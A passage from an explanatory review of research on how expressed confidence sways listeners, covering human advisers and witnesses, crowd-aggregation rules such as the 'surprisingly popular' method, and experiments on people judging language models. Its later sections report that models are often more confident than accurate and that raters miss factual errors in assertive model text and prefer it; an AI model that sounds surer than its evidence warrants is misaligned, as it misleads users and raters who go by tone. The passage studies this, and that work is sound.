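| Whether each answer was right, for a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Whether each answer was right, free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Participants who learned nothing about the adviser's accuracy moved their own estimates almost all the way to a confident adviser's estimate. With no record to go on, they could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and were swayed as much by those who were always wrong as by those who were always right.

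### When checking costs something

In the version with a fee, participants could give up one lottery ticket before each photograph to learn afterwards whether the adviser had been right. One ticket was half the most they could earn on a photograph, and only 44% of them ever checked.

Participants were less likely to check confident advisers than unsure ones. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% paid for a check at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Over the five photographs, they bought an average of 0.63 checks for a confident adviser and 1.58 for an unsure one. Confident advisers who were always wrong were therefore less likely to be found out than unsure advisers with the same record. Participants would have done better to check the confident advisers more, because they relied on those advisers more.

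Confident advisers had about twice as much influence as unsure ones among people who never paid (0.83 against 0.42), but confidence made no difference among those who paid at least once. Sah and colleagues warn that people chose whether to pay, so those who did may have been more sceptical to begin with.

Participants did not rate confident advisers reliably higher than unsure ones on qualities such as trustworthiness and competence, yet they moved further towards the confident advisers' estimates. People who would deny being impressed by a confident manner may still act on it. In this condition, confident advisers still gained influence when they were wrong.

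### When the record is in plain view

When participants learned for free whether each answer was right, they gave the lowest ratings to confident advisers who were always wrong, an average of 2.39, compared with 2.98 for unsure advisers who were always wrong. Among advisers who were always right, confidence made no reliable difference to ratings. An earlier study by Sah and colleagues, with 184 people, had nearly the same result, except that participants rated correct advisers slightly higher when they were confident than when they were unsure.

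Advisers' influence depended on their past accuracy, and their past confidence made little difference. In the earlier study, participants then received correct advice about five more photographs, with no confidence attached. They moved 84% of the way towards the estimates of advisers who had been right before and 54% of the way towards those of advisers who had been wrong. So listeners penalised confident error in their ratings, but in their estimates they gave less weight to anyone who had been wrong. The 54% may be too high, because the formula ignores direction and would count moving away from a distrusted adviser's estimate as being influenced by it.

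Price and Stone's experiments with fictional financial advisers seem to contradict this, since their students learned how the stocks had done and still preferred the overconfident adviser. According to Sah and colleagues, the two advisers always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, but the overconfident one added 15 points to the probability. Both were right on 18 of 24 stocks, so the overconfident adviser was closer to the outcome on 18 stocks and further from it on six.

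Students might have preferred the overconfident adviser even after paying attention to the record, because his forecasts could be closer to the outcomes on average. Suppose both advisers were right 75% of the time. The moderate one always gave a 75% chance, which would be perfect calibration, and the overconfident one always gave 90%. The average distance between forecast and outcome would be 37.5 points for the moderate adviser and 30 for the overconfident one. The moderate adviser does better only if large misses are penalized more than in proportion to their size, as they are in the scoring rules that researchers often use. For example, squaring the distances, which few people would think to do, gives him a score of 0.1875 and the overconfident adviser 0.21, where lower is better.

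Sah and colleagues offer other explanations. Price and Stone's students did not have to make their own forecasts and apparently earned nothing for judging the advisers well, so they may not have been very attentive. The advisers' confidence also differed by only 15 points, compared with about 65 in the weight experiments. Real advisers are probably more like Price and Stone's than those in the weight experiments, since few people are 95% sure and wrong five times in a row. A mildly overconfident speaker can therefore remain persuasive even when listeners know their record, especially if the speaker is usually right.

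Confidence expressed in everyday words seems to affect listeners similarly to confidence expressed in percentages. Wesson (2005), in *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, reports nine experiments on verbal expressions of confidence. Feedback on speakers' performance changed how listeners saw them and used their answers, but the speakers' confidence still influenced listeners. People also relied more on a speaker's confidence when they were less sure themselves.

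### What a confident mistake costs

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error did more damage to a witness who had been confident about it than to one who had not. According to the British Psychological Society's summary of one of their experiments, people at first found the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the less confident witness more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, so people seem to have treated it as evidence of how far they could trust the witness's confidence in general.

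Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* that listeners assume a speaker is well calibrated until they learn otherwise. The researchers also found that a speaker's credibility depends on whether the speaker had good reason to believe the claim.

In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) repeated one of the 2008 experiments online with 108 people. Two witnesses to a car accident identified the same man as a passenger, one with confidence and one without. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which to believe. They did this again after learning that the identification was wrong, and a third time after learning that the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In a new experiment with 109 other people, the identification turned out to be right, but camera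 footage then showed that neither witness could have seen the passenger's face.

| What participants knew | Confident witness's rating | Unsure witness's rating | Believed the confident witness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Wrong identification:* testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| It was wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| *Right identification:* testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
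| It was right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Nobody could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The reversal after the mistake replicated clearly, but the recovery was weaker. Pozzi and Mazzarella report that in the original experiment, the confident witness regained all his lost credibility and again outscored the unsure one. In the replication, his rating stayed slightly below where it started and was not reliably higher than the unsure witness's.

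A witness who mistakes a suspect's identical twin for the suspect has been honestly misled, like someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. Listeners are right to forgive such a mistake when deciding whether to trust the witness on other matters. But they can forgive it only if they learn about the twin, and listeners usually learn that a question was deceptive, if at all, only after acting on the answer.

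These witnesses were imaginary, and the participants had nothing to lose by believing the wrong one. Each participant also rated both witnesses three times, learning one new fact before the second and third ratings, so they may have guessed that they were expected to change their minds. The weight experiments, in which accuracy earned lottery tickets, are better evidence about how people act on advice. Their free-feedback results match those of the witness studies on reputation, but not on influence.

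Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest a reason why listeners punish confident mistakes. On their account, a confident speaker accepts a greater loss of reputation if the message proves wrong, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. If people could sound sure at no risk, everyone would do so, and listeners would learn to ignore confidence.

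In three of the four experiments by Vullioud and colleagues, participants heard the same advice from a confident and an unconfident person. They were more likely to follow the confident person, but trusted the unconfident one more after the advice turned out to be bad. The researchers also found that when advice proved wrong, participants lost more trust in people they had followed for their confidence than in people they had followed for their apparent competence.

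This explanation works only if mistakes come to light often enough. Suppose sounding sure gains a speaker an amount *G* each time, and an exposed mistake costs *L*. If the speaker is wrong a share *w* of the time and a share *d* of the mistakes come to light, sounding sure pays whenever

*G* > *w* × *d* × *L*.

A speaker who is wrong 30% of the time, and loses five times as much from each exposed mistake as they gain each time they sound sure, still gains overall if fewer than two-thirds of their mistakes come to light. In the experiment with a fee, listeners checked less when a speaker sounded sure, so a smaller share of that speaker's mistakes came to light.

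How people express confidence may matter too. Pozzi and Mazzarella point out that gestures, facial expressions and posture are vaguer than words, and so commit a speaker to less. Answering first probably also commits people to less than saying they are sure. A student in the shape task who typed "A" before their partner could sway the partner without claiming to be sure, and would have had little to answer for if A was wrong.

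### Judging a record without knowing the answers

Listeners who never learn the right answers can still compare a speaker's answers with their own. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) suggest that people do this by using their own confidence in place of feedback. If I am sure of my answer and you disagree, I conclude that you are probably wrong and trust you less next time. I learn less about you from a disagreement when I was only guessing.

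In their first experiment, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for less than a fifth of a second and judged which contained more. A recorded adviser then agreed or disagreed, saying either "I'm sure" or "I think", and the volunteers could change their answer. The four advisers differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. Half of the volunteers learned after each trial whether their final answer was right. The advisers' mistakes were independent of the volunteers' own, and volunteers could tell the better-calibrated advisers from the others with or without feedback.

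In later experiments where advisers and volunteers tended to make the same mistakes, volunteers who got no feedback misjudged the advisers. To see why, suppose a listener is right 70% of the time. An adviser who is right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes will agree with the listener on 62% of questions (both are right on 56% and both are wrong on 6%). An adviser who makes exactly the same mistakes as the listener is right only 70% of the time but agrees on every question, so a listener who judges advisers by agreement will prefer the worse one.

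Deceptive questions produce this kind of shared mistake. If a listener is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, another person who confidently says Sydney seems reliable, while the man who had lived in Canberra seems overconfident, even though his answer is correct. The surer the listener is, the more trust the man loses.

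## Telling which questions mislead the confident

Deceptive questions are hard to recognise in advance, but a group that could do so would know when to ignore its surest member. On Koriat's line questions, a fifth of which were deceptive, pairs that always took the surer member's answer would have been right about 71% of the time. Switching to the less sure member's answer on the deceptive questions would have raised this to about 75%.

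### Why answers and confidence are not enough

In the three-clue example, 78.4% of people choose the answer that the clues favour, and on average they are more confident than the people who don't. This is true even if the favoured answer is false, so someone who sees only the answers and confidence ratings sees the same pattern on ordinary and deceptive questions. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, found across 16 experiments that on questions most people got wrong, those who chose the wrong answer were consistently more confident than those who chose the right one.

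Better reasoning would not remove the problem. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) prove this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* by imagining people who reason perfectly and are asked two questions. One is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't; Harrisburg is), and the other is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

Their example, restated in whole numbers, assumes that everybody knows the following odds. A city like Philadelphia is the capital in 21 cases out of 36. If it is the capital, 20 people in 21 have a clue that points to yes. If it isn't, two people in three still do, because the city is famous. So across 36 such cities, a person can expect a "yes" clue for 20 that are capitals and 10 that are not, and a "no" clue for one that is a capital and five that are not. Someone with a "yes" clue should be 20/30, or 67%, confident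 that the city is the capital, and someone with a "no" clue should be 5/6, or 83%, confident that it isn't.

A city like Columbia is the capital in only 12 cases out of 36. Two people in three have a "yes" clue if it is, and one in six if it isn't. The same calculation gives these results:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering yes | 67% | 67% |
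| Confidence of those answering no | 83% | 83% |
| Right answer | no | yes |

Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give both questions the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. A majority vote gives "yes" for both, and slating gives "no." Weighted voting also gives "no," because the two "yes" votes weigh 0.69 each and the single "no" vote weighs 1.61. It is wrong about Columbia even though everyone is perfectly calibrated, because each person's confidence already includes the shared knowledge that cities like Columbia are seldom capitals, and adding up the votes counts that knowledge once per voter.

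### Can people sense that a question is deceptive?

A misleading question might still feel odd. Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items*, tested this by warning students that most people had got some questions wrong and asking them to pick those out. In the first experiment, 20 students judged his lines and shapes. In the second, he also told a new group that exactly half the pairs were deceptive. In the third, 50 students judged geography questions, such as whether Toronto or Venice is further north.

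| Questions | Ordinary questions called deceptive | Deceptive questions called deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines and shapes, some deceptive | 51% | 53% |
| Lines and shapes, exactly half deceptive | 49% | 51% |
| Geography | 41% | 36% |
| Geography, with the right answer shown | 35% | 64% |
| Short problems, half with a tempting wrong answer | 20% | 45% |

(The geography rows count only questions with a clear majority.)

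In the first three experiments, the students did no better than chance. Despite the warning, students in the first experiment still got only 30% of the deceptive pairs right and were surer of their wrong answers to those pairs than of their right ones.

In the fourth experiment, another 23 students saw the right answer before judging each geography question. They could then tell the misleading questions from the others fairly well, presumably by noticing whether they would have got each one wrong themselves. Koriat thinks this is how researchers, who have the answers in front of them, fill their tests with misleading questions, but a group deciding whom to believe doesn't have the answers.

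The exception was the last experiment, which used problems like the bat-and-ball puzzle. In one, a frog at the bottom of a 30-metre well climbs two metres each day and slides back one each night. The quick answer is that it takes 30 days to get out, but it gets out on day 29. Students who had up to 20 seconds per problem were more than twice as likely to call these problems deceptive as ordinary sums, though they still missed more than half of the deceptive ones.

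Koriat's explanation is that the wrong answer to such a puzzle comes from a quick hunch and the right one from working it out, so people can notice a conflict between the two. On questions about lines and capital cities, right and wrong answers come from the same process, so people notice no conflict. He calls the comparison only suggestive, because he has no clear way to tell which process produced an error. The pattern is still discouraging for groups, because people can best sense a trick on problems with provable answers, where a good argument could have led the group to the right answer anyway.

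The students showed one faint sign of hidden awareness. When a pair of lines or shapes really was deceptive, they were about two points less confident in their judgments of whether it was. This did not happen on the geography questions, and a two-point difference is far too small to help anyone with a single question.

### Asking people what others will say

Koriat's students had done much better at a different task before the warning, when they guessed which line or shape most people would choose. They picked the popular answer about four times in five, whether it was right or wrong. People often know which answer others believe, even when they can't tell whether it is right.

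Prelec and colleagues use this knowledge to tell the two capital questions apart. Each person answers the question and predicts what percentage of the others will answer yes. The group then chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which Prelec and colleagues call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

An imaginary voter who answers yes on Philadelphia thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is the capital. If it is, about 95% of people will say yes, and if it isn't, 67% will, so the voter's best prediction is 86%. A voter who answers no thinks Philadelphia is less likely to be the capital and predicts 71%.

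| Illustrative shares | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" votes predicted by those answering yes | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" votes predicted by those answering no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

"Yes" gets 67% of the vote on both questions, but that is less than voters predicted on average for Philadelphia and more than they predicted for Columbia. The rule works for these voters because every prediction lies between the two possible shares, 67% and 95% for Philadelphia, while the actual share is one of those two. "Yes" always gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, so the true answer always gets more votes than the average prediction.

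Real people need not reason this precisely. When Prelec and colleagues put the Philadelphia question to 33 people at MIT, those who answered yes expected almost everyone to agree with them. Those who answered no expected to be outnumbered, since someone who knows about Harrisburg usually also knows that most people don't. The two sides were about equally confident, so weighting the votes by confidence did not overturn the wrong majority, but using their predictions of other people's answers did.

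### How much the rule gains

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were more confident on average, though that difference could be due to chance.

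Both gallery professionals and students know that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so they hesitate to say that any particular one does. A typical professional put a $100,000 work above $30,000 about 30% of the time, but a majority of the professionals did so only about 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrects for this hesitation by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from a half to about a quarter.

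The gains varied a lot with the questions. The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals, where every question asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, which easily misleads people who go by fame. It cut errors by only 14% on trivia, even though most people in a pilot had been wrong on about half of the questions. The average prediction of how others would answer was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. When people have little idea what others think, the rule mostly follows the majority.

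The surprisingly popular method also can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Prelec and colleagues claim only that it finds the best answer given the evidence the group holds. If an illusion fools everyone equally, there is no informed minority to make the right answer surprisingly popular. People can also cheat by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people for honest answers and predictions.

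### Forecasts, and votes among language models

Forecasting is a harder test, because no one knows the answer yet. The surprisingly popular rule at first seemed to do well at predicting American football games, but Marcellin Martinie then alerted the researchers to a coding error. Lee, Danileiko and Vi report in *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* that the rule picked the winner in 170 of 256 games, not 174 as first reported. The most common prediction among the same self-described experts was right slightly more often.

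One of their games shows how the rule can go wrong. Only 22% of people predicted that the Cleveland Browns would beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but on average, people had expected only 20% to do so. The rule therefore chose the Browns, who lost. It can't distinguish a two-point gap caused by inside knowledge from one caused by a few optimistic fans.

In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three more tests, all preregistered. They also quizzed people to find out who knew the subject.

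| Forecasts and forecasters | Majority vote | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Football, best quiz scores | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Elections, best quiz scores | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

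The rule did best when the forecasters knew their subject, which makes sense if it works by finding an informed minority. It did worst, compared with the majority, among people who merely thought they were experts. But its advantages were between one and seven more correct forecasts out of 110 to 465, so luck could explain any of them. In all three tests, statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat every combination of participants' answers in the table, though on football the majority pick of media commentators did even better, at 65.0%.

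Tests among language models are few and small. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found the surprisingly popular rule no better than a majority vote among models. It estimated the expected votes from how likely one model was to give an answer when another had given its own. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), a small OpenAI model answered each question 16 times in eight classification tasks, and weighting the votes by its stated confidence beat a plain majority. The researchers present this only as an illustration, and 16 answers from one model are more like one person answering repeatedly than like a group. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that when models talk to each other first, some small ones end up confidently agreeing on false claims, though the researchers caution that much larger models may behave differently.

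### How sure to be when the kind of question is unknown

Someone who can't identify deceptive questions can still limit the errors those questions cause. In *How the "Wisdom of the Inner Crowd" Can Boost Accuracy*, Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues compared two ways of combining two confidence ratings. Maximizing, like slating, takes the higher rating and its answer. The other method averages the ratings.

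Suppose someone answers Sydney with 80% confidence one week and Canberra with 60% the next. Maximizing gives Sydney at 80%. Averaging treats 60% for Canberra as 40% for Sydney, which gives Sydney at 60%. With two ratings, averaging always favours the same answer as maximizing, so it can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. It changes only how sure the person ends up, which matters if they have to decide whether to bet on the answer or look it up.

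Litvinova and colleagues scored confidence by its squared distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. In this example, maximizing gives 80% confidence in Sydney and averaging gives 60%. If Sydney is wrong, maximizing scores 0.64 and averaging scores 0.36. If Sydney is right, they score 0.04 and 0.16. Averaging is therefore better by 0.28 when Sydney is wrong and worse by 0.12 when it is right, so maximizing is better here only if the more confident answer is right more than 70% of the time.

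In their simulations, averaging improved on a single rating for every kind of question, including those that most people get wrong. Maximizing beat averaging only when people were right more than about 60% of the time, so it may not be the better choice even for a question that most people answer correctly.

They then checked three real data sets in which people had rated the same questions twice. The questions covered city populations, Koriat's lines and shapes, and general knowledge. Averaging improved the scores in all three. Maximizing made them worse everywhere except on the lines, where it made no clear difference. Scores got worse even in the general-knowledge study, where only 12% of the questions were clearly misleading, mainly because maximizing made people more overconfident.

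Each pair of ratings came from one person. Litvinova and colleagues expect stronger effects between two people, whose ratings overlap less, but did not test this. When people have separate evidence, two who agree should be surer together than either is alone, but averaging leaves them no surer. Averaging is a cautious choice for people who don't know how much of their evidence they share.

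## How people judge language models that sound certain: experiments with raters and users

People who ask a language model about an unfamiliar subject are often in the same position as the participants in the weight experiments who never learned whether their adviser was right. They have a firmly worded answer but no record of the adviser's accuracy to judge it by. The firm wording may also be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which current models, like people, were on average more confident than accurate. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

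### Believing, relying and preferring

Researchers have measured whether people believe, rely on or prefer language models' answers that sound certain, and these measures are easy to confuse. People believe an answer to the extent that they think it is right. They rely on it when they act on it without checking, and prefer it when they choose it over another answer or give it a higher score. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. It notes that records of real conversations show what users type next, but seldom what they believed or did afterwards.

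Someone may check the packet even when 80% sure that a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine, yet write down its answer to a pub-quiz question when only 55% sure of it. A rater may prefer a clear summary to a clumsy one without judging which is more accurate.

How belief turns into reliance depends on the stakes. Suppose that using a right answer gains *a* points, using a wrong one loses *b* points, and looking the answer up scores nothing. Using the answer pays, on average, when the chance that it is right is above

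*b*/(*a* + *b*).

Using a model's answer without checking it is worthwhile only if the answer is likely enough to be right. The threshold is 50% if a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, and 90% if it loses nine times as much. Suppose a hedge lowers someone's belief in an answer from 70% to 45%. With the 50% threshold, they should stop using the answer, but with the 90% threshold, they should have been looking it up anyway. The same wording can therefore have a large effect on reliance in one experiment and none in another, even if it changes people's beliefs equally in both.

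### Factual errors in assertive text

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reported an early experiment on belief. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to write assertively, as if they knew the topic very well, or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if they did not. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and some outputs were written with none of these instructions.

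This produced 1,500 outputs. One group of crowd workers scored their overall quality from 1 to 5, another group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the text was. The researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the actual number of errors. The table excludes outputs in which the model refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowd workers | Outputs with a factual error, according to the researchers |
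| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found errors in cautious text at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive text at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. The pattern was similar for outputs that misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed a fact in the article. Crowd workers found this problem in 2.6% of assertive outputs, and the researchers found it in 19.3%.

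The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests that they had little time to do so. They earned 60p for checking a pair of outputs for seven kinds of error, and median earnings were above £13 an hour, so a pair typically took less than three minutes. People in such a hurry probably go by their general impression. An earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues supports this. Workers marked an answer as less factual when it belonged to a different question, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

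The crowd figures also combine several workers' verdicts, mostly by majority. An error that only one worker in four noticed would be counted as missed, so individual workers probably caught somewhat more errors than the table shows.

The researchers' own figures are based on 300 outputs spread over five kinds of instruction. The percentages fit 14 errors in 57 assertive outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Hosking and colleagues call their checks expert annotations, but they were testing their own hypothesis and concede that the checks are not strictly unbiased. They also noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

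The main finding holds despite these doubts. Crowd workers marked factual errors three times as often in cautious text as in assertive text. If tone had not affected their judgments, the cautious text should have contained about three times as many errors, but the researchers found only half as many.

### What people think a model knows

Hosking and colleagues asked whether an output contained an error, which is a coarse measure of belief. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

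Users don't normally see the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer. Steyvers and colleagues compared these probabilities with people's estimates of how likely the models' answers were to be right. They measured resolution as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for someone who can't tell them apart. The models' probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

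People also overestimated how often the models were right. This finding depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the models' range of confidence fairly evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. These questions, like Koriat's deceptive ones, were probably harder than a typical sample, so people who assumed they were typical would have overestimated the models. The choice of questions can't explain people's poor resolution as easily, because the models had much better resolution on the same questions.

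In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their hidden probabilities. People's estimates followed the wording and differed clearly between the three levels for every model. Longer explanations also raised people's estimates. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with 34 for its short ones and 9 for those that gave only the answer and the level of certainty. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest.

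Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates from people who happened to have seen wording that matched the model's hidden probability, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. In this subset, estimates were better calibrated and had better resolution for all three models.

But matching the wording to the model's probability did not make people's own answers more accurate in the multiple-choice experiments, where they answered after seeing the model's answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A hedge could signal that an answer was doubtful, but people didn't know enough to find a better one.

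People who thought they knew a subject well were not reliably better than others at judging the model's answers (60% against 58% for GPT-3.5). But self-rated knowledge is a weak measure of expertise. Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Hosking and colleagues had specialists judge answers in their own field, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a doctor or a lawyer would be as easily swayed by tone.

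### Using the answer or looking it up

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) let people say they would look an answer up instead of relying on an AI, an option that Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked. The questions were about the capitals of little-known countries, so that people would have to go by the AI's wording. In the first experiment, 25 people in the United States saw questions along with the opening words of a reply from an AI assistant called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer itself. Each person chose 106 times between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up later.

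Participants relied on Marvin 89% of the time when its reply opened with a strengthener, 86% when it was a plain statement, and 10% when it opened with a hedge. Milder phrases fell in between, at 64% for "I'm fairly certain it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 44% for "I think it's". Each of these three figures comes from 25 people, so one person's choice moves it by four points.

The result for plain statements matters most in practice, because the models Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 rarely expressed any degree of certainty unless asked. Users therefore mostly saw plain statements, which they treated almost like claims to be sure. When the researchers did ask the models to express certainty, the wording gave some indication of accuracy. On four-choice questions, where a guess is right 25% of the time, 53% of answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of answers with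 hedges.

In three further experiments, each with 25 new participants, people saw Marvin's whole answer and learned after each of 50 rounds whether their decision had been good. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking up the answer themselves. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

For one group, Marvin's confident answers were always right and its hedged answers always wrong. For another group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently worded, and for the last group, five of the first 20 were right but hedged. In the final 30 rounds, all three groups saw confident wording only on right answers and hedging only on wrong ones.

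| Marvin's wording in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in the last 30 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure on five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Unsure on five right answers | 66% | 98% |

The group for whom the wording was always a perfect guide made good decisions 97% of the time overall.

People in the overconfident condition relied on Marvin's wrong but confident answers 73% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but it seems reasonable given how the game was scored. About 10 of the 15 confident answers in the first 20 rounds were right, so someone who relied on all of them would have gained five points, while someone who looked them all up would have gained none. By the rule above, relying on an answer is the better choice whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants could have done better only by spotting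 the wrong answers. They had a slight ability to do this, since they relied on about 85% of the right confident answers (calculated from the reported averages), compared with 73% of the wrong ones.

In the last 30 rounds, people who had seen those five confident errors still made about four bad decisions each, even though they only had to follow the wording. People who had seen five needless hedges made fewer than one. Some of the first group's bad decisions came from relying on hedged answers. Zhou and colleagues report that this group did so 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the first experiment. The other bad decisions presumably came from rejecting confident answers that were now right. This resembles what happened to the human witnesses who lost credibility over a confident mistake.

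The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out people who were not trying. This may have hidden some of the harm, because the people most confused by the errors would also have scored badly. Scores did not affect pay. The drop in reliance from about 90% to about 10% in the first experiment is probably close to the largest effect that wording can have, since people had nothing else to go on and lost nothing by being wrong.

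### When the evidence is within reach

The effect of stated certainty is smaller in more realistic tasks, where people can look at the evidence as well as the wording. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from a fact-checking dataset. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

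People used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the stated certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below. Whether the verdict was correct mattered much more. People used correct verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones 35.7%.

Even the 16-point effect of certainty may not be entirely due to the displayed figure. Each claim had a fixed certainty from the model, and there were only two claims for each combination of high or low certainty and right or wrong verdict. The model could be less certain when its documents disagreed, which would also have given people who read them reason to hesitate. Participants said they used the certainty figure in 31% of their decisions and the documents in 68%.

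Warren and colleagues expected a written explanation of why the model was uncertain to help people more than one that only justified its verdict. The type of explanation made no reliable difference to how often people used the verdicts, and neither did leaving the explanation out. People still found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none.

Trust was also only loosely related to reliance. People who said at the end that they trusted the system more had used its verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.43, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in reliance. Even that correlation is uncertain, because Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations between trust and agreement in each of the three groups that saw different explanations. Combining these groups could hardly produce a clear positive correlation unless they differed greatly in trust,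 and the researchers found no such difference, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.

The documents may have helped because they were easy to open. About 64% of participants opened both of them for every claim. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, according to Warren and colleagues. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer only weakly, so a source that people don't open can do harm.

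A hedge can encourage people to check an answer, but it helps only if the model hedges on answers that are likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided at each turn whether to accept what an AI system told them. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the 36 turns on which the system was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. People's ratings of how confident the system was fell by 50 points, but their estimates of how likely it was to be correct fell by only 17. Acceptance of the system's correct turns hardly changed.

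The researchers also let the system decide when to hedge, using a measure of its own uncertainty, and 69% of its hedges fell on wrong turns. People accepted 41% of the hedged wrong turns, compared with 57% without hedges, and 49% of the hedged right turns, compared with 87% without hedges.

So for every 100 hedges, people accepted about 11 fewer wrong answers and about 12 fewer right ones. These figures are rough, and the drop for the wrong turns could easily be chance. But they show how hedging can do no good even when more than two-thirds of the hedges are on wrong answers, if people would otherwise have accepted most of the right ones. On wrong turns that the system failed to flag, acceptance rose from 56% to 62%, though this may also be chance. Once people have learned that the system sometimes hedges, an answer without a hedge may seem safer, as Marvin's plain statements did.

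### Which answer raters prefer

In these reliance experiments, people decided what to do with a single answer. Companies that train models on raters' choices usually ask which of two replies is better. Hosking and colleagues' quality scores are closer to this kind of comparison, because workers saw two outputs side by side and scored each by how happy they would be to receive it.

Those scores correlated with both assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that they can't tell the direction of the influence, since people may see an answer as assertive because it is good. The wording of the task makes this more likely. Workers rated assertiveness by judging how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a well-argued answer is persuasive even when its tone is modest.

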